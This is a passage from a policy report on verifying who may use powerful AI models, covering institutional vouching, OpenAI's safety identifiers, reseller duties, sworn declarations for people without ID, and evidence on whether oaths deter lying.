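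In the third tier, the host watches each account over time for activity that doesn't fit the declared purpose, such as repeated alerts or unexpected patterns of access. A person must review the case before the host suspends anyone. The second and third tiers both depend on the purpose the institution approved in the first. If that purpose is vague, nearly everything the user does will seem to fit it.

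Feldman and colleagues did not test the framework. They report no trial with an institution, no false-alarm rate, and no attempt to get an impostor through. Their claims that hosts could adopt it immediately and that researchers would face little extra work are therefore predictions.

The Federal Select Agent Program, the US system for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens and toxins, is a precedent. Each institution registers, appoints a responsible official and controls access day to day, but the Justice Department also carries out security risk assessments of individuals. In the basic version of the AI framework, nobody outside the institution investigates the researcher beyond a search of government lists. Feldman and colleagues suggest federal vetting only as a harder option for the riskiest models. The precedent is most relevant to those models, so a lawmaker who cites it should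 include the government's role.

### Insiders, lax institutions and outsiders

Vouching does little against a malicious person the institution trusts. The resentful hospital administrator has a real job and a clean record, and a virologist with worse intentions could have both, because an institution knows only what colleagues have noticed. Feldman and colleagues accept that slow, careful misuse by an insider would be hard to detect, and that no access control fully solves the problem. A provider can reduce the risk by asking a second specialist to confirm the project, because the insider must then deceive or recruit someone who understands the work. It can also let the approval expire when the project ends.

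Lax institutions create a risk for everyone, because an impostor needs only one sponsor. Even an impostor who is unlikely to persuade any one institution will probably succeed after approaching enough of them. Feldman and colleagues treat an institution's refusal to sponsor someone as a warning sign, but the host learns of a refusal only if the institution reports it. A rule that relies on vouching should therefore require institutions to report refusals, and should give the applicant a chance to respond.

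An institution that repeatedly vouches for bad users, or fails to deal with misconduct, could lose access. That threat should worry a large university, but in the fourth tier even the first failure could be catastrophic. The host may also hesitate to cut off thousands of honest, paying researchers because of one person. Feldman and colleagues expect competition to discourage enforcement, so they propose that hosts share a list of banned users and institutions. This would stop a banned user from moving to another host, but a mistaken ban would follow an innocent person to every host that uses the list, and the framework leaves appeals to each host. A milder penalty, such as a fresh review of every user the institution has vouched for, may deter more because the host would be more willing to use it.

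A hostile state could even set up its own institution. The framework's designers acknowledge that it is not a complete defence against this. They see its main strength as deterring lone actors and making misuse harder.

Independent researchers may be honest but have nobody to vouch for them. Under the framework, an institution could sponsor an outsider if it vetted the person, supervised the work and accepted the consequences of misuse. The sponsor would take on a risk and often get little in return, so it would probably choose people it already knew. Feldman and colleagues see little reason for unaffiliated people to have tools that could design pandemic agents. Their argument strongly supports restricting those tools, but only weakly supports barring the same people from asking less dangerous questions about biology.

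Small organisations are in a similar position. A start-up with two founders can prove that it exists but can't easily separate duties or appoint an independent overseer. OpenAI's Discovery level suggests that providers could include such applicants by giving them a more limited model under closer monitoring. For people who need more, a provider could pay an outside biosafety committee to review their projects, so that access wouldn't depend on knowing someone at a university.

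### When the customer is not the person typing

All these checks assume that the approved customer is the one using the model. But a software company may build a research assistant on a provider's API and sell it to hundreds of clinics. The provider has verified the software company, but the people using the model are at the clinics.

OpenAI avoids this problem with GPT-Rosalind by forbidding resale. Approval covers internal work by authorised staff, and an organisation may not share logins or offer the model to outsiders through its own product. For its ordinary models, OpenAI encourages developers to know their own users. Its *Safety best practices* says users should generally have to register and log in, and that requiring a credit card or identity card reduces risk further.

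OpenAI also recommends, but does not require, that developers send a "safety identifier" with each request. This is a code for one end user, which the developer creates by hashing the person's email address or username (converting it into a fixed string that doesn't show the original). OpenAI can then link one person's requests without learning who they are. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes how a company that relays requests between developers and providers can pass these codes to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

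If OpenAI is highly confident that a user has broken its rules, it can block that user's code without affecting the developer's other customers. It says it may currently do this for risky or suspicious activity in biology or chemistry. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI sends a warning. If such requests continue, usually for seven days, it cuts off the whole organisation's access to the model.

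The codes have several weaknesses. A blocked person may open a new account with the developer and get a new code, so OpenAI tells developers to prevent this. They may also have a different code in another developer's product. A dishonest developer could invent its end users. If the ransomware crew registered as a software company, it could send each question under a new code, and OpenAI would have to block the whole organisation to stop it. Mistakes are hard to correct because OpenAI says it can't currently unblock a code.

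The company that deals directly with end users should identify them, because it controls their logins and can ask them for documents. The provider should verify that company, set the requirements for each tier, and monitor requests, since only the provider can compare them across all its developers. But a reseller earns money from every customer it accepts and bears little of the harm if one of them is malicious, so the provider should rely on it less as the possible harm grows. In the four-tier scheme, they could divide the work like this:

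| Tier | What the provider checks | What the developer or reseller checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No check | Its own account with the developer | Nothing |
| 2. Reachable account | The developer's business registration | A working phone number or email address for each user |
| 3. Identified person | The developer's procedures, including through covert tests | Each user's identity, declared use and permission from the network's owner |
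| 4. Vetted institution | Each user's institution, identity and project | Nothing, because the provider deals with the institution directly |

User codes should be compulsory from the second tier upward. In the third tier, the developer would also record which person each code stands for. Investigators could then trace a dangerous request by combining the provider's logs with the developer's records, and the provider wouldn't need a file of names for every product built on its model. This fails if the developer loses its records or disappears, so the provider should periodically test whether the developer can match a code to a person.

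In the fourth tier, a hospital that wanted to use a restricted biology model inside software it bought from another company would apply directly to the model's provider. The software company would then connect the hospital's approved account to its product, but this would not allow it to offer the model to other customers.

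## Letting people without documents swear instead

Some honest people can't pass a documentary check because they have no suitable document. A rule could let them sign a sworn statement of their identity instead, which would expose them to prosecution if they knowingly lied.

### Who has no document to show

The best US figures come from a 2023 survey of 2,386 adult citizens. *Who Lacks ID in America Today?* (Rothschild, Novey and Hanmer, 2024) estimates that nearly 2.6 million adult citizens, just over 1 per cent, have no government-issued photo identification. The Center for Democracy and Civic Engagement's *Who Couldn't Verify Their Citizenship and Identity* still relied on this estimate when the US Senate debated voter identification in 2026. The estimate is rough because 1 per cent of the sample is only about two dozen people. It also excludes residents who aren't citizens.

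A check like Anthropic's would probably exclude more people than that, because it refuses expired documents. Nearly 21 million adult citizens have no current driving licence. Many of them will have a passport or a state identity card, so the number without any acceptable document is between the two figures. Another 28.6 million have a current licence with an old name or address, which could cause a mismatch when a service compares their details with other records.

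Poorer, disabled and Black people are more likely to have no driving licence. Rothschild and colleagues found that 23 per cent of people with incomes under $30,000 had none, current or expired. Among disabled people it was 20 per cent, compared with 6 per cent of people without disabilities. Among Black citizens it was 18 per cent, compared with 5 per cent of white citizens. The most common reason people gave was that they don't drive or don't like driving. About a fifth cited obstacles such as cost, unpaid fines or missing paperwork. None of these reasons suggests that someone would misuse an AI model.

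More than 800 million people have no official proof of identity, according to the World Bank's *Global Progress in Identification*. Over half are children whose births were never registered, which leaves fewer than 400 million adults. The number of adults without a photo document may be higher, because some official proof has no photo. In sub-Saharan Africa about 80 per cent of adults have identification, and in nine countries the share is below 70 per cent.

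People without identity documents often lack the obvious substitutes too. About 41 per cent of adults without identification told World Bank surveyors that they couldn't buy a SIM card, so they may have no phone number to give a provider. Many also can't open a bank account.

People who normally have documents can also lose them. Suppose a thief steals a hospital security worker's wallet on the morning of a ransomware attack. Anthropic does not accept temporary paper documents for its identity check, so the slip that many licensing offices issue while they print a new card would not help. An AI rule that copied only the documentary half of the US bank rule would exclude this worker.

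### What a sworn statement is in law

The traditional form is the affidavit, a written statement that the signer swears is true before a notary or another official who can take oaths. A notary usually has to identify the signer first, often from a photo document, which the signer may not have. Many US states let the notary rely instead on personal knowledge of the signer, or on a witness who knows them.

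US federal law also allows a cheaper option, a written declaration that needs no notary. Under section 1746 of title 28 of the U.S. Code, the declaration has the same force as a sworn one if its author signs and dates it and states under penalty of perjury that it is true. FindLaw's *28 U.S.C. § 1746* (2024) gives the wording: "I declare under penalty of perjury that the foregoing is true and correct." A signer outside the United States must add that the declaration is made under US law. The section doesn't cover depositions, oaths of office, or oaths that someone must take before a particular official other than a notary.

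Section 1746 applies only where a federal law, or a rule or order made under one, requires or permits a sworn statement. If a provider simply adds "under penalty of perjury" to its own sign-up page, lying there probably isn't federal perjury. Lawmakers who want the penalty to apply should write the declaration into the rule itself.

Federal perjury carries up to five years in prison. The Department of Justice's *Perjury Cases*, an archived manual for prosecutors, says that false statements in these unsworn declarations can be charged under either of the two main perjury statutes, though it calls the case law extremely limited. Prosecutors must show that the signer did not believe the statement, so an honest mistake about an address is not perjury. They must also show that the statement was material, meaning that it could have affected the decision.

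In an affidavit of identity, the signer swears to be a particular person, which is already true or false and can be checked against other evidence. An affidavit of purpose is a promise not to misuse the model. Someone who signs it sincerely and changes their mind a month later has broken a promise but has not lied. To convict a signer of perjury, a prosecutor would have to prove that they already meant to misuse the model when they signed.

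A statement of purpose is therefore more useful if it sticks to present facts. A provider can check the statement "The hospital employs me, and its head of IT approved this scan on 3 March", and a court can find it false. But the resentful administrator could still swear to it truthfully.

An affidavit of identity replaces a passport or a licence, so only people without documents need one. A provider could ask for an affidavit of purpose even from someone who has shown a passport, because it supports a legitimacy check.

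### New York's oath bill

New York's Assembly Bill A1342 would require every user of the AI systems it covers to swear an oath about their purpose. Assembly member Clyde Vanel and three colleagues introduced it in January 2025. It covers systems that can generate images, video, audio or writing indistinguishable from what they imitate, alter existing media just as convincingly, or help someone watch people without their consent (New York State Senate, *Assembly Bill A1342*, 2025). Almost any current chatbot would meet the test for writing. Since the bill has no tiers, a hospital employee who wanted help with a spreadsheet would swear the same oath as a colleague who wanted to analyse malware.

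The company operating the system would have to make every user sign in to an account. Each user would then affirm, under penalty of perjury, that they have not used the system in certain ways and will not do so. The forbidden uses include making content that could foreseeably injure someone, promoting illegal activity, and spreading known falsehoods to mislead the public. Most of the list covers only conduct that is already illegal. The promises are mainly about media and speech, so a ransomware crew that asked for a list of a hospital's exposed services would break only the general promise about illegal activity.

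The form would warn users that a false statement is a class A misdemeanour under section 210.45 of the state's Penal Law, punishable by up to 364 days in jail. The offence covers written statements that the signer knows to be false, so someone who signs sincerely in January and plans a fraud in March has not committed it, though they may be guilty of another crime.

The company would have to send a copy of each oath to the state attorney general within 30 days. If a chatbot had a million users in New York, the attorney general would receive a million oaths and hold a list of people who use AI, nearly all of whom had done nothing wrong. Investigators could learn much the same by asking the company for a particular user's oath when they had a reason to.

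A company that knowingly failed in these duties would owe three times its profit or $3,000 for each oath, whichever was greater. Ten thousand missing oaths would cost at least $30 million. This penalty would give companies a strong reason to collect signatures but no financial reason to check whether they were genuine.

The bill doesn't require the company to check who is signing. A member of the ransomware crew could sign with a stranger's name and address, and within a month the attorney general would have a record pointing to the stranger. Lying about the name might be an offence, but prosecutors would first have to find the person who did it. The bill avoids excluding people without documents only because it doesn't require anyone to prove their identity.

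FastDemocracy's *A 1342* (2025) records no votes on the bill, whose last recorded action is a second referral to the Assembly's consumer affairs committee on 7 January 2026. The Senate version from the previous session also stayed in committee, according to the New York State Senate's page *Senate Bill S8206* (2024). The current session runs through the end of 2026, and supporters will have to reintroduce the bill if the legislature doesn't act by then.

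### Swearing to vote

US elections are the most familiar example of accepting oaths in place of documents. Ballotpedia (2025) counts 15 states that let some or all voters sign an affidavit of identity at the polls, and seven that let another voter or an official vouch for someone.

Delaware comes closest to accepting an oath alone. A voter without proof of identity affirms that they are the person listed in the election district's record, according to *Voter ID Laws* (2025), a survey by the National Conference of State Legislatures. Connecticut also asks for the voter's address and date of birth. Idaho makes it a felony to knowingly make a false affidavit. Since 1 July 2026, according to the ACLU of Idaho, voters using the affidavit must also give a date of birth or the number of a licence or state identity card, which an election judge verifies before handing over a ballot.

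Even Delaware's oath relies on safeguards that an AI provider would lack. Election officials have a list of registered voters, so an impostor has to name someone on it who hasn't yet voted, and each successful lie gains only one vote. An AI provider has no list of everyone who might legitimately apply, and an impostor could use an account opened under a false name for months. For the hospital's security team, the nearest equivalent to the voter list would be the staff directory, if the hospital agreed to confirm names from it.

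Other states delay counting the vote. In Florida, someone without identification casts a provisional ballot, and officials count it only if the signature matches the one on file. An AI provider can't use this method, because it can't take back an answer it has already given.

In Iowa, another voter registered in the same precinct can swear, in front of an election official, to the identity and residence of a person without documents. Nobody may do this more than twice on one election day, which limits how many false voters a dishonest witness can bring in. An AI rule could easily include the same cap. Alabama lets a voter cast a regular ballot if two election officials identify them and sign sworn statements saying so. This is stronger evidence, but it depends on the officials knowing the voter.

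States also differ over who may use the fallback. NCSL reports that Indiana counts the ballot of a voter without identification if they return after election day and swear that they are too poor to get it or have a religious objection to being photographed. North Carolina accepts more reasons, including a lost or stolen card and a pending application, according to Ballotpedia's *Voter ID in North Carolina*. North Carolina's approach suits AI services better because it would cover the hospital worker with the stolen wallet, and a narrow list would exclude honest people without doing much to stop liars.

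### Flying without identification

At US airports, a traveller's own statement of who they are is now only the first step in identifying them. Passengers without acceptable identification used to give their name and address and answer questions about themselves, usually from a government call centre, but a thief with enough stolen personal data might have been able to answer too. In a November 2025 notice, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) announced an automated replacement that uses biographical details, biometrics or both to establish who someone is and match them to the result of their watch-list check.

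The new system, called ConfirmID, began on 1 February 2026. Travellers who pass it may still face extra screening or be turned away, and they must verify their identity again each time they use it. TSA may also limit how often someone can use it if they repeatedly arrive without identification.

Unlike a bare oath, this system includes a search of records. If doubt remains, officers can reduce the danger by searching the passenger and their bags more thoroughly. An AI provider could similarly monitor a user whose identity is in doubt more closely and block the riskiest requests. But in *$45 Fee Option for Air Travelers Without a REAL ID* (2026), TSA tells travellers to bring any government-issued identification they have, so the system may work better for someone with an old-style licence than for someone with no document at all.

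ConfirmID also gives some idea of what such a check costs. TSA first set the fee at $18 for ten days' use, then raised it to $45 two weeks later after revising its estimates of costs and demand. Money Talks News' *Flying for the Holidays Without a REAL ID Costs $45* (2026) shows that travellers were still paying that in November. The fee is meant to recover the whole cost, including building the system. Wybitul put an ordinary identity check at under two dollars, so a fallback could easily cost twenty times as much per person.

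Charging the cost of the fallback to the people who use it would charge the most to those least able to pay. In its original fee report, TSA estimated that about 1 per cent of air travellers, some 25,000 a day, have no acceptable identification and probably won't get any. If 1 per cent of an AI provider's verified users needed a $45 fallback, splitting the cost among all verified users would add 45 cents each.

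### Referees and references

NIST's identity standard has the most detailed fallback, which relies on other people rather than the applicant's oath. Trusted referees, who may work for an outside body, decide whether to accept an applicant. Applicant references know the applicant and vouch for them, but have no say in the decision.

A referee can help people who can't get the required evidence, such as homeless people, victims of identity theft and people displaced by a disaster. NIST requires services to train referees to spot forged documents, compare faces with photos, and recognise signs that someone is coercing or manipulating the applicant. When no official record exists, the referee may check whether the details on several weaker documents agree. The service must record why it used a referee, who the referee was, what evidence the applicant showed and what the referee decided. An auditor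 can use this record to find out how a false account was approved.

NIST allows an applicant reference to vouch for a person's identity, for one detail such as an address, or for a circumstance such as homelessness. Iowa's witness adds a second oath, while NIST's reference must first pass identity proofing at the same level as the applicant or a higher one. The service must explain the legal consequences of vouching, and it may record the reference's statement and take a signature. If it needs to confirm how the two people know each other, it must ask for evidence, such as a notarised power of attorney or a professional certification.

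NIST recommends both roles but generally doesn't require them, though services must accept references for applicants under 18. A service that offers several ways to prove identity must design them to give comparable assurance overall. A signature alone doesn't give assurance comparable to a passport, because the signer can write any name. The standard allows these exceptions only at the first two of its three assurance levels.

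NIST's *Use of Trusted Referees*, guidance for an earlier edition of the standard, suggests notaries, legal guardians, medical professionals and people with power of attorney as trusted referees. A provider can look up their positions, and most have a licence or an official appointment to lose.

### A workable design

An AI rule could combine a sworn declaration, an identified witness and a referee. The declaration should contain facts that someone can check. For a member of the hospital's security team, it might read:

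> My name is Dana Cole. I was born on 4 May 1988 and live at 12 Mill Street, Dayton, Ohio. I have used no other name. I have no valid photo document because a thief took my licence on 7 December 2026 and the state has not yet replaced it. I have no other verified account with this provider. Dayton Valley Hospital employs me as a security analyst. Its head of IT, Lee Marsh, has given me permission to scan the hospital's network until 31 January 2027. I intend to use this access only for that work. I declare under penalty of perjury that the foregoing is true and correct. Executed on 8 December 2026.

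The first paragraph is the affidavit of identity and the second is the affidavit of purpose. Every sentence can be checked except the one about intention, which covers what Cole intends when she signs, not what she will do later. The rule should state that access depends on every item, so that a lie about any of them is more likely to count as material. The form should explain the penalty in plain language above the signature. The provider should keep the declaration and release it to investigators on a lawful request, but should not send copies of all declarations to the state.

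The witness should be an adult, such as a colleague, doctor or shelter caseworker, who has passed the provider's document check and has known the applicant for at least a year. They should sign their own declaration explaining how they know the applicant. Following Iowa, the provider could let each person vouch for two applicants a year, with a higher limit for registered organisations such as shelters, whose staff may know many people without documents.

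The applicant and the witness would then join a video call with a trusted referee. The witness confirms that the person on screen is the one they know, which links the name to a face as the photo on a licence normally would. The referee looks at any papers the applicant has, such as a birth certificate, a payslip or a police report about the theft, and compares the details with any available records. The referee also phones the hospital, on a number found independently, to confirm Cole's job and her permission to scan. With the applicant's consent, the provider keeps a photo from the call so it can later confirm that the same person is renewing.

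A ransomware crew could use one of its members as the witness. That member would have to show a genuine identity or get a forgery past the document check, and could then vouch for only two false accounts a year with that identity.

The access should match the evidence behind the declaration:

| Evidence | What it opens | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration alone | Tier 2 at a lower usage limit, for people with no phone number or payment method | One year |
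| Declaration, plus a telephone call in which the employer confirms the applicant's identity and job | Tier 3 work on the employer's own systems, during an emergency | 14 days |
| Declaration, witness and referee | Tier 3 work for the project or network named in the declaration | 90 days, renewable |

The periods are suggestions. Fourteen days should cover most emergencies and leave time to arrange a witness. Ninety days will often be enough to replace a lost licence. The emergency route is weaker than the full one, so a provider should offer it only to organisations it verified before the emergency.

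A sworn statement should not be enough for access to the fourth tier, where one mistake could lead to mass casualties. A scientist without documents who needs restricted pathogen data would have to obtain a document first, and their institution could help with the cost and the paperwork.

Some people will still have no document after 90 days, perhaps because they are stateless or their government cannot or will not issue one. The provider should let them renew with a short call to the referee and a fresh declaration. After a year without problems, it could extend each renewal to twelve months. It should ask why they still have no document, but should not refuse them just because the answer hasn't changed.

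## Why a sworn statement is weak against grave misuse

A sworn statement protects against misuse only if the threat of punishment changes what people do. Honest users don't need the threat, and the people who could do the most harm, such as an operator working for a foreign state or someone planning mass murder, have the least reason to fear it.

### How the threat is supposed to work

A person can sign a false statement as easily as a true one. A document test might expose a forged licence, but no one can tell that a sworn statement is false without comparing it with other evidence.

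An oath can therefore help only by deterring liars before they sign. A liar has to expect investigators to work out who signed and discover that the statement was false, and then expect a court to punish the lie. If the chances of these events are *i*, *d* and *p*, and the sentence for lying is *L* days, the expected punishment is

*i* × *d* × *p* × *L*.

Because the three chances are multiplied together, the threat of punishment is weak if any one of them is very low. If each chance is one in two and the sentence is 364 days, the expected punishment is about 45 days. If the liar signs with a stranger's name and the chance of identification falls to one in fifty, the expected punishment drops below two days.

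This is a particular problem for an affidavit of identity, because someone who lies successfully about their name is harder to find and so avoids most of the risk of punishment. A lie about purpose doesn't have this effect if the provider has already checked the user's passport.

A sworn statement also works only if the person signing it fears the penalty for lying. Someone who breaks into a hospital's network already risks years in prison for the attack. If that doesn't deter them, another year for lying on a form probably won't either.

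Four kinds of user show where the threat fails:

| User | Do they expect investigators to find them? | Do they expect punishment for the lie? | Do they mind it, given the penalty for the crime? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A curious student who scans the hospital's network without permission | Yes, because they gave their own name | They think it possible | Yes, because they expected no penalty at all |
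| A petty fraudster who wants help writing fake invoices | Only if the provider has verified the name | Probably not for one small fraud | Somewhat, because the fraud itself may bring only a short sentence |
| A foreign state operator | No | No, because their own government protects them | No |
| A person planning mass murder | Perhaps, but only after the attack | It makes no difference to them | No, because they already face life in prison or expect to die |

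The oath influences the student mainly by informing them. A student who has to swear that the hospital's head of IT approved the scan learns that the scan needs approval, and may stop there. Whether the oath deters the fraudster depends on whether anyone has checked the name on it. The state operator lies to foreign companies as part of the job and can sign as many oaths as the work requires.

The penalty for a false statement is too small to deter a would-be murderer, and a prosecution after the attack comes too late to save anyone. The false statement could help only if someone checked it beforehand and called the police, in which case the check would have prevented the attack.

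### Gun buyers who sign a false form

US gun sales provide some of the best figures on what happens to people who make false statements. Buyers sign Form 4473 to certify that they may legally buy a gun, and a false answer can bring a fine, imprisonment or both. A background check then compares the buyer with official records.

GAO's *Law Enforcement* (2018), a report from the US Congress's audit office, followed the cases from fiscal year 2017. Federal checks covered 8,606,286 transactions and led to 112,090 denials, or about 1.3 per cent. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) sent about 12,700 of these denials to its field divisions for investigation. By June 2018, federal prosecutors had brought 12 cases.

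Not every denied buyer had lied. Some may not have known that an old conviction still counted, and some records are wrong. *Few prosecutions for denied background checks* (2018), a blog post that quotes the audit, includes a warning from state troopers in Oregon and Virginia that their states' criminal histories can be inaccurate. The share of buyers who lied and faced prosecution was therefore higher than one in 9,340, but the figures don't show by how much.

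Prosecutors had reasons for bringing so few cases. Federal officials told GAO that these cases can take significant effort and may do little for public safety compared with gun violence cases. ATF generally referred a case only if it had an aggravating feature, such as a violent felony on the buyer's record. State prosecutors said it was hard to prove that buyers knew the law prohibited them from having a gun. Prosecutors would probably treat false AI declarations in much the same way, since an office with a ransomware attack to investigate is unlikely to spend months on a student who exaggerated their job title.

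The rate depends heavily on how much effort a government makes. Officials in 10 of the 13 states that GAO selected said they didn't investigate or prosecute denied buyers. But one state reported about 1,900 referrals for prosecution in 2017 and about 470 convictions.

The federal prosecution rate may also have changed since 2017. *Thousands Lie To Try And Buy A Gun* (New, 2019), a CBS News report, found that false-statement prosecutions in one Texas district rose from one in 2017 to four in 2018. ATF told GAO in 2019 that it had begun sharing more information about denials with state intelligence centres, which could lead to more cases.

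The background check, not the signature, prevented these sales. The buyers had to sign the form, and the threat printed on it didn't stop them from trying. The threat may have stopped other people, who read the form and left the shop, but they don't appear in these figures.

### Less than an hour in jail

The gun figures allow a rough estimate of how much an AI oath might deter. Under New York's oath bill, the maximum penalty for a false statement would be 364 days in jail. If prosecutors charged liars at the same rate as denied gun buyers, the expected sentence would be

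364 days × 12 ÷ 112,090 ≈ 0.039 days, or about 56 minutes.

This illustration uses a rate measured elsewhere, because New York's bill isn't law and nobody has measured the rate for its oath. The estimate is too high partly because it assumes that every prosecution ends in the maximum sentence. It is also too high because it starts with people whose answers a background check has already contradicted, and a company that files its users' oaths unread would catch far fewer liars. But it is too low in another respect, because some of the denied buyers were honest. If only half of them had lied, the expected sentence would double to just under two hours.

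Changing the assumptions shows what matters most:

| Share of liars punished | Expected sentence if the maximum is 364 days | Expected sentence if the maximum is five years |
|---|---|---|
| 12 in 112,090, the federal gun rate | 56 minutes | Under 5 hours |
| 1 in 100, an invented rate | 3.6 days | 18 days |
| 470 in 1,900, the rate in the strictest state | 90 days | About 15 months |

Raising the maximum sentence from 364 days to five years, the federal maximum for perjury, multiplies the expected sentence by five, while raising the conviction rate from the federal level to the strictest state's multiplies it by more than 2,000. The state's rate counts convictions per referral, not per denial, so the true difference is smaller but still very large. A lawmaker who wants an oath to deter people should therefore fund checks on sworn statements before increasing the penalty.

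Suppose a fraudster would pay $1,000 to avoid a day in jail. Avoiding an expected 56 minutes in jail is then worth about $39, so any lie that earns more than that is worth telling. Most people don't calculate like this. The threat probably has the most effect on the least dangerous people, because a nervous first-time user may imagine prison on reading the word "perjury", while an experienced fraudster knows that people rarely go there for it.

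Better enforcement can deter a fraudster from lying under oath, but not someone whom the courts will never reach or who is ready to die.

### False statements about chips and weapons

Sellers of weapons and advanced chips often ask who will use the goods and where. The buyer's answer, called an end-user statement, resembles an affidavit of purpose. Smugglers can make millions of dollars from a false statement, so these cases are more like grave misuse of AI than gun sales are.

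The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes a buyer who signed two such statements. In October 2023 he ordered 750 servers for about $170 million, supposedly for a company in Thailand, and certified that they weren't going to China. Six hundred of them contained a chip that needed a licence for export to China. The following April he tried to order 500 more for a second Thai company and signed another certificate. The three defendants had allegedly planned to send the servers to China all along. These are allegations, and the defendants are presumed innocent.

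Both orders failed for reasons unrelated to the certificates. During the first order, staff at the server company noticed that one of the buyer's associates ran a firm in China. They also thought it odd that nobody from the Thai company was on the emails. The chip's manufacturer then tried to verify the user in Thailand and couldn't. Similarly, a declaration from someone who says they work at a hospital gives an AI provider a claim to check by phone.

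A well-funded liar can defeat some checks too. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes a scheme in which false records named a Southeast Asian company as the end user. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers. At least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in 2025, according to the indictment. The conspirators allegedly used a hair dryer to move serial-number labels onto dummy servers, which they then showed to inspectors.

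One of the three men, a broker named Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026 (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). The second had pleaded not guilty, and the third was still a fugitive (Tom's Hardware, *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*). A foreign state operator who lied to an AI provider would probably be as hard to arrest as the fugitive.

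Other smugglers get someone else to make the statement. *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas, describes a complaint which alleges that straw purchasers, who buy goods on behalf of someone else, falsely said that chips were for customers in the United States or in countries where exports need no licence. A verified user could deceive an AI provider in the same way, by swearing to a legitimate purpose and then passing the model's answers to a ransomware crew.

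Even a statement from a government can be false. In the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Peter Dimitrov Mirchev* (2025), prosecutors allege that middlemen corruptly obtained a Tanzanian certificate for 50 AK-47 rifles. The certificate said the rifles were solely for Tanzania's military, but the defendants allegedly meant them for a Mexican drug cartel. The certificate cost about $35,000, nearly as much as the $38,000 paid to a manufacturer for the deal. After the rifles were seized, one of the men allegedly produced another false document stating that Tanzania had received them.

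That price might discourage someone who wanted only 50 rifles. But one defendant allegedly offered to get certificates for later deals in return for a 2 per cent commission. The group was also discussing an order worth about €53.7 million, on which the commission would be roughly €1.1 million. Buying a false statement becomes cheaper relative to the prize as the prize grows, whereas a safeguard against grave harm should do the opposite. A letter from a hospital's officer has the same weakness if the crew can bribe the officer, which is another reason for a second person to confirm projects in the fourth tier.

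The penalties in these cases are much heavier than 364 days. The main charge in the $2.5 billion server case carries up to 20 years. The arms defendants face between ten years and life if convicted, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of Virginia (*Bulgarian arms trafficker and three others indicted*). Actual sentences can be much shorter than the maximum, however. Clough (2026) reports that a court sentenced a man to one year and one day for conspiring to export AI chips unlawfully (*Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

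Punishment also comes slowly. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced an arrest on 1 October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* dates the alleged shipments to 2023 and 2024 and says that false paperwork named permissible end users. An arrest two years later can still stop a smuggler from sending more servers, but it would come far too late if someone had used a false declaration to get help with a pathogen.

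Prosecutions show that people will sign false end-user statements when they expect a large profit, even if they risk decades in prison. They don't show how often the statements fail, because they include only the lies that investigators discovered, and would-be smugglers who gave up when they saw the form leave no record.

### Buyers of chemicals for explosives

The European Union uses declarations to control some chemicals that have ordinary industrial uses but can also be used to make homemade explosives. The public generally cannot buy the most dangerous ones, but businesses can buy them for their work. On the official form, *Customer's Statement*, business customers give their name, proof of identity, company, trade and intended use, and declare that they will use the product only for that purpose.

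According to a summary from the European Parliament, the seller must also assess whether the intended use fits the customer's trade. A seller with reasonable grounds for doubt may refuse the sale and must report the attempt. This makes the declaration more useful than a bare oath, because a false answer can lead the seller to refuse the sale that same day. Like the declared-use check for cloud customers, however, it is weak against a buyer who has set up a plausible company.

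There is little public evidence on how well these declarations work. A briefing by the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2018) said the EU's earlier rules left it unclear how sellers should identify legitimate professional users. The current regulation required the European Commission to evaluate it by February 2026. In November 2025, the Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) still described the evaluation as under way and gave no findings.

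Members of the public who need a restricted chemical must get a licence and face strict checks, while people who present themselves as professionals face fewer checks. In *Preparing Bomb Attacks by Exploiting Professional User Status*, Hübelbauer (2026) argues that this imbalance lets some self-described professionals buy under false pretences. He compares the legal rules, so his analysis doesn't show how often such purchases succeed.

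Hübelbauer also compares these chemicals with finished explosives. The EU relies on a customer's declaration for the ingredients, but a public authority must verify that a recipient is legally authorised to acquire explosives before they can change hands. An AI rule could draw a similar line. A declaration might be reasonable for general questions about laboratory methods, but a working exploit or restricted advice about a pathogen is closer to a finished explosive.

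The gap between professionals and the public is also a reason for providers not to ask fewer questions of users who tick "security professional" or "researcher", because attackers will tick that box. Providers should check whether these users are professionals, as OpenAI and Anthropic do in their vetted programmes.

### What experiments on honesty have found

Oaths do make some people more honest. *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 21,506 people in Britain and the United States played an online game for real money and could evade tax. Ten of the 21 oaths tested raised tax compliance significantly, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points, compared with taking no oath.

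According to a summary by IESE Business School, the most effective oath referred to the specific behaviour, and it worked better when people retyped it than when they ticked a box. Oaths that appealed to morality or social responsibility had surprisingly little effect. An AI provider should therefore ask a user to type "The hospital's head of IT has approved this scan" rather than "I will use this service responsibly". The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) would let companies make this kind of change to its broad oath only with the attorney general's permission.

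Other experiments have had mixed results. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, a signed promise to tell the truth reduced the share of dishonest messages from 56 to 41 per cent, though the statistical evidence for the overall drop was fairly weak. The effect was stronger for selfish lies than for lies that benefited both people. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* found that oaths reduced lying slightly across several studies, but in one of them people who took the oath lied more. It also notes that earlier research, especially outside the laboratory, had found no evidence that such oaths work.

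A designer has no good reason to expect a signature at the top of an AI form to make users more honest. In 2012, Shu, Mazar, Gino, Ariely and Bazerman reported that people filled in forms more honestly if they signed at the beginning instead of the end, and some government agencies adopted the idea. In 2020 the same researchers, with two colleagues, reported that six new experiments had found no such effect. The next year, outside researchers presented strong evidence that someone had fabricated data in the original study's car insurance experiment, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper.

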